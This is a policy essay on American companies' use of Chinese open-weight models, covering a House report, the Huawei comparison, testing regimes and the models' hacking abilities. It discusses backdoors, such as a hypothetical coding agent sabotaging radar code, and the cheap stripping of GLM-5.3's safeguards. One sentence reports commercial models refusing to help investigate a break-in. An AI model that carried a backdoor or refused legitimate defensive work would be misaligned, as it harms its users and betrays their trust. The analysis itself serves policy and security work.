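This is good evidence that large American companies depend on Chinese models for everyday work, but not that the models have harmed anyone. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. IANS reports that the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American servers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation that any of the three companies had broken the law, though it covers only about the first 20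 of the report's 50 pages.

The chairmen make five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose the models for their price, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and no American open model competes on the same terms.
3. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models, and American firms also sell training data to Chinese laboratories.
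4. The Chinese state promotes open release to make other countries dependent, and developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss some of their behaviour.

The evidence for the claim about dependence mostly concerns what the Chinese state wants. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These phrases are revealing, but Alibaba also has commercial reasons to give models away, since some people who try them will rent its servers.

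The committees also examined Chinese military purchasing. IANS reports that a July tender for an army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. American companies use some of the same model families. The tenders show that the army finds these models useful, but not that anyone has tampered with the copies foreigners download.

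Some of the report's 12 recommendations would help people find out which models they are running, through a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials. Others would fund an American open-weight programme and have the government test Chinese models systematically. The main restrictions would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver for federal work. These restrictions would apparently still let Airbnb use Qwen for customer support.

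The best reason for the government to intervene is that companies may underestimate risks that fall mostly on other people. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery of the think tank FDD, who expects businesses to "ignore security and safety issues" for a lower initial price. DoorDash, for example, has a strong incentive to protect its own data but a weaker one to worry about the whole country becoming dependent on Chinese developers.

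Part of the case is secret, because the committees received classified briefings and the report has a classified annex that only members of Congress with access can take into account. Its public annexes cover Zhipu's connection to the Chinese military and state support for developers. Proof of a planted backdoor would change the argument completely. The chairmen's restrictions are fairly narrow, which suggests that they have no such proof, although they may have had other reasons.

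### The Huawei comparison

The chairmen think Chinese AI models are following the same pattern as network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, with higher stakes. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The comparison between Chinese models and Huawei network equipment is weakest on remote updates. Network equipment needs new software throughout its life, normally from the manufacturer. An update could make a harmless Huawei radio dangerous, but a phone company that refused updates would leave known security holes open. A downloaded Qwen model stays the same until the user replaces it, and the user can test the replacement first. The comparison works much better for DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek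 can change the model at any time.

A model is also physically easier to replace than a radio. It only requires loading different files, often on the same server, while replacing a radio requires buying a new one and sending a crew up a tower to swap it with as little interruption to phone service as possible. That physical work is a large part of why removing the Huawei equipment cost so much, which weakens the chairmen's argument that AI is the harder case because a radio "can be physically removed and replaced".

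Opponents of exclusion are right that AI models are harder to trace than telecom equipment. A phone company knows where its radios are, and each one has a maker's name and serial number. But anyone can rename a model and build it into another product, as Anysphere did. A company could delete every Qwen file on its servers and still be using a Chinese model through its programmers' coding tool. Lineage tests help, but buyers usually don't have the weights of the models in the products they use.

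The difficulty of replacing a model varies a lot, even within one company. DoorDash estimated that it could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Embedded models are harder to replace because engineers have written prompts for them and adapted other software to the format of their answers, all of which has to be tested again with the new model. That can be expensive, but replacing an American model would take similar work.

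The Huawei comparison is therefore a better argument for keeping records than for a ban. Requiring every supplier to name its base model would let a company quickly find and remove Chinese models if evidence of a backdoor appeared. Without such records, even a justified ban would miss many of these models.

### How dependence could grow

Airbnb can keep using the Qwen files it already has, but it could still become dependent on Alibaba's next version and on the tools and knowledge its staff have built around Qwen.

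Licences can change between versions. The House chairmen note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence. Z.ai, however, released GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Alibaba can't withdraw the rights to Qwen3 that it has already granted, because the Apache licence is irrevocable, but it could charge for Qwen's successors. Airbnb would then have to pay, move to another model or stay with an old one.

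An old model loses value fairly quickly. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in spring 2026. If the Chinese government stopped developers from publishing new versions, a company that kept using V4 Pro would be about 20 months behind a year later, assuming American progress continued at the same pace. The old model would also become easier to attack, because people would keep inventing jailbreaks and hijacking methods that its developer had not trained it to resist.

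Tools tie a company to a model in less obvious ways. Engineers often adapt a model by training a small set of add-on weights that work only with that model, so Airbnb would have to train new ones if it replaced Qwen. That would be fairly cheap if it had kept the training examples, but they might be hard to collect again if it hadn't. The tests it uses to decide whether a summary is good enough might also be hard to recreate.

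A company can limit this dependence without giving up the model. It can keep its training examples and tests separate from Qwen, and use them every few months to train and test a model from another country. It would then know roughly how long a switch would take and how much quality it would lose. DoorDash's six-month estimate is useful because few other companies seem to have made one.

### Testing every model

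MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes mandatory safety tests for every model, regardless of origin. Only models that passed could be sold or offered in the United States. The Atlantic Council also opposes a categorical ban on Chinese open models, which it calls "imprudent and short-sighted", and wants the government to regulate conduct instead.

Test results vary enough between models to make a rule based on testing attractive. In the Gray Swan competition, Amazon's Nova was easier to hijack than Moonshot's Kimi K2, yet a rule based on origin would keep Nova and exclude Kimi. It would also exclude both GLM-5.2, which resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried, and the much weaker DeepSeek R1-0528. Under a testing rule, a Chinese developer could get back into the market by improving its model.

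The rule has a serious problem with open-weight models, because the version that passes the test may not be the one people use. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes how GLM-5.3's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after changes costing an estimated $4,400. Regulators would have to decide whether to test a model as released or after someone had removed its safeguards. GLM-5.3 might pass the first test even though anyone with about $4,400 could make the same changes, while probably no highly capable open model from any country would pass the second.

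Supporters of exclusion who worry about deliberate backdoors aren't reassured by good test scores, because tests are much better at finding accidental weaknesses, such as a model being easy to hijack. A sensible buyer could combine the two approaches by requiring good test results from every model and also considering the developer's country for the most sensitive work.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a combination of this kind. It argues that rushing to ban the models is "bound to fail" because nobody can recall downloaded weights, but that the status quo is also untenable. Restricting only critical uses is difficult too, it argues, because a start-up's code may later end up with a defence contractor.

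Fedasiuk would require models served by American cloud companies to meet minimum scores. This is easier to enforce than a rule for everyone, since regulators know who the few large hosts are. Fedasiuk expects the requirement to exclude many Chinese models without naming China. A company could still download an excluded model to its own server, but would then be responsible for its own testing.

China might cooperate with a system that did not single it out. In a related article, MacCarthy suggests that China could adopt similar tests or rely on the American results, starting with talks about how each country assesses risks. A ban based on nationality would give China little reason to take part.

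### Non-Chinese open models

Another option is to offer users better alternatives. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) expresses concern that Americans will have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

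That ranking exaggerates the problem for companies with simple needs. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft and France's Mistral all offer open-weight models, and OLMo comes with its training data. Several of these are probably reliable enough for a firm that only needs to sort invoices. The gap matters more for difficult work such as programming. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* describes it as the most capable open-weight model for coding.

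American developers have limited reasons to close the gap in open models themselves. A company that has spent billions on a closed model earns money by selling access to it, and an equally good free model would compete with that product. This is the main argument for public funding of open models. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

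Funding American models, unlike banning Chinese ones, doesn't require anyone to search private servers or decide how much Qwen a merged model may contain. It could also help countries that American law doesn't reach. Fedasiuk argues that restricting Chinese models won't make American ones more attractive to buyers who care most about cost, so the American models have to be cheap and good.

If the government required developers to publish their training data in return for funding, users could also check more than they can with Qwen or most American models. But a competitive programme would take time and would have to keep producing new versions, because even a good release would soon be out of date. A capable American open model would also be as useful to criminals as a Chinese one.

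### Attackers with a capable free model

Backdoors, political slant and dependence threaten the people who use a Chinese model. Criminals can also use one to attack organizations that don't, for example by breaking into a hospital's network. Two models released in the summer of 2026 made the danger of such attacks more serious.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 did better overall than GLM-5.2, but it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

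The agencies also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A well-run bank would be much harder to break into, because the simulated network had no active defenders, contained a deliberate path for the attacker, and was already accessible to the attacker at the start. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this.

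Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more worrying. Z.ai made it by further training the same base model as GLM-5.2 and wrote that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its controls. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier because of its hacking ability.

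*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known V8 flaw in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. On another test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%, Mythos Preview at 6% and GLM-5.2 at none. One researcher let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

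Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers reached similar conclusions. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that it trails the best closed models by six to seven months. UK AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro.

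Defenders have those months to fix their software, using the best closed models, before attackers can get similar abilities for free. Some people disagree about how much damage will follow. According to Lambert, cited in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That is mildly reassuring, but a criminal running GLM-5.3 on a private server leaves no record with Z.ai, so investigators may often fail to identify the model.

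The House chairmen point to break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

An American ban on using Chinese models would hardly reduce this danger. Law-abiding companies in the United States would delete their copies and avoid whatever risks come with running them. But the ban would not deter a criminal willing to rob a bank, and it might not cover one in another country. The weights would also still be available from sites in China.

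A ban could leave defenders worse off. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company after commercial models refused to help. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have access to such tools too. This argument serves Z.ai's interests, but small teams often can't get access to the restricted American models.

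Controls on hosting might help a little. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, so most criminals would need to rent processors or find someone else running it. American cloud companies could refuse to serve it to customers they can't identify, which would make attacks less convenient but wouldn't stop well-funded groups. Only the developer or the Chinese government can prevent the release of the next model. For this risk, talking with China and fixing vulnerable software faster would probably achieve more than banning companies such as Airbnb from using Qwen.

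### A hospital and a defence contractor

Whether the benefits outweigh the risks to the user depends on the job. For example, a hospital and a defence contractor might each consider using a recent Chinese model, downloaded from the developer's account. The hospital wants summaries of patient records, and the contractor wants an agent to write code for a radar system. Both know that no test can rule out a backdoor.

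Suppose a hospital used a Chinese model to summarize patient records, running it on a server with no internet connection and giving it no tools. A doctor would read each summary and check anything important against the record. The records could not reach China, and a political slant would hardly ever matter. A backdoor could at worst make some summaries wrong, which any model will sometimes do by accident.

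The hospital should therefore choose mainly by accuracy. Suppose it tests two models of similar size on 1,000 old records. The Chinese model omits something important from 2% of its summaries, and the best non-Chinese model does so in 4%. At 50,000 summaries a year, the Chinese model would make about 1,000 fewer of these mistakes. This large, measurable benefit outweighs a small chance of a backdoor that can only produce the kind of error doctors already check for.

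If the two models did equally well, the hospital should pick the non-Chinese one, because it would avoid a small risk and cost about the same to run. An American hospital would also have to consider the chairmen's proposal for critical infrastructure, which could include health care. Whether summarising records counted as a high-risk function would depend on how Congress worded the rule.

The contractor's agent would read confidential code, run commands and write software that ends up in a weapon. The law forbids DeepSeek's models on Pentagon contracts, so suppose the contractor is considering GLM-5.2. A firewall and limited permissions can keep the agent from sending the confidential code out, but they don't check the code it writes. A backdoored model could insert a subtle flaw only when a file mentions radar. The contractor would also be a much more attractive target for a foreign state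 than the hospital.

Using GLM-5.2 instead of Opus 4.6 would save little money. If the agent did 10,000 tasks a year, each costing what UK AISI's tasks did, Opus 4.6 would cost $151,700, while renting Thomas's server for GLM-5.2 would cost $140,160, a saving of $11,540. If finding and repairing sabotaged code would cost $50 million, that saving would justify the risk only if the chance of sabotage were below about 1 in 4,300 a year. The chance may well be lower, but the contractor cannot show it.

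Mistakes are also harder for the contractor to undo. The hospital can switch models and redo the summaries, but if the contractor deletes its agent, the agent's code will still be in the radar, and someone will have to review all of it. So the contractor should exclude Chinese models and products built on them from this work, and ask the maker of any coding tool which base model it uses. If its code can't leave the building, it can run an American open-weight model on the same server. The agent may be less capable, but that is probably acceptable for radar software.

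Either choice could change with the task. The case for a Chinese model would be much weaker if the hospital let it enter prescriptions, because a hidden fault could hurt a patient before a doctor noticed. If the contractor only wanted to translate published brochures on an offline computer, and its contracts allowed Qwen, the security case against using the model would be weak.
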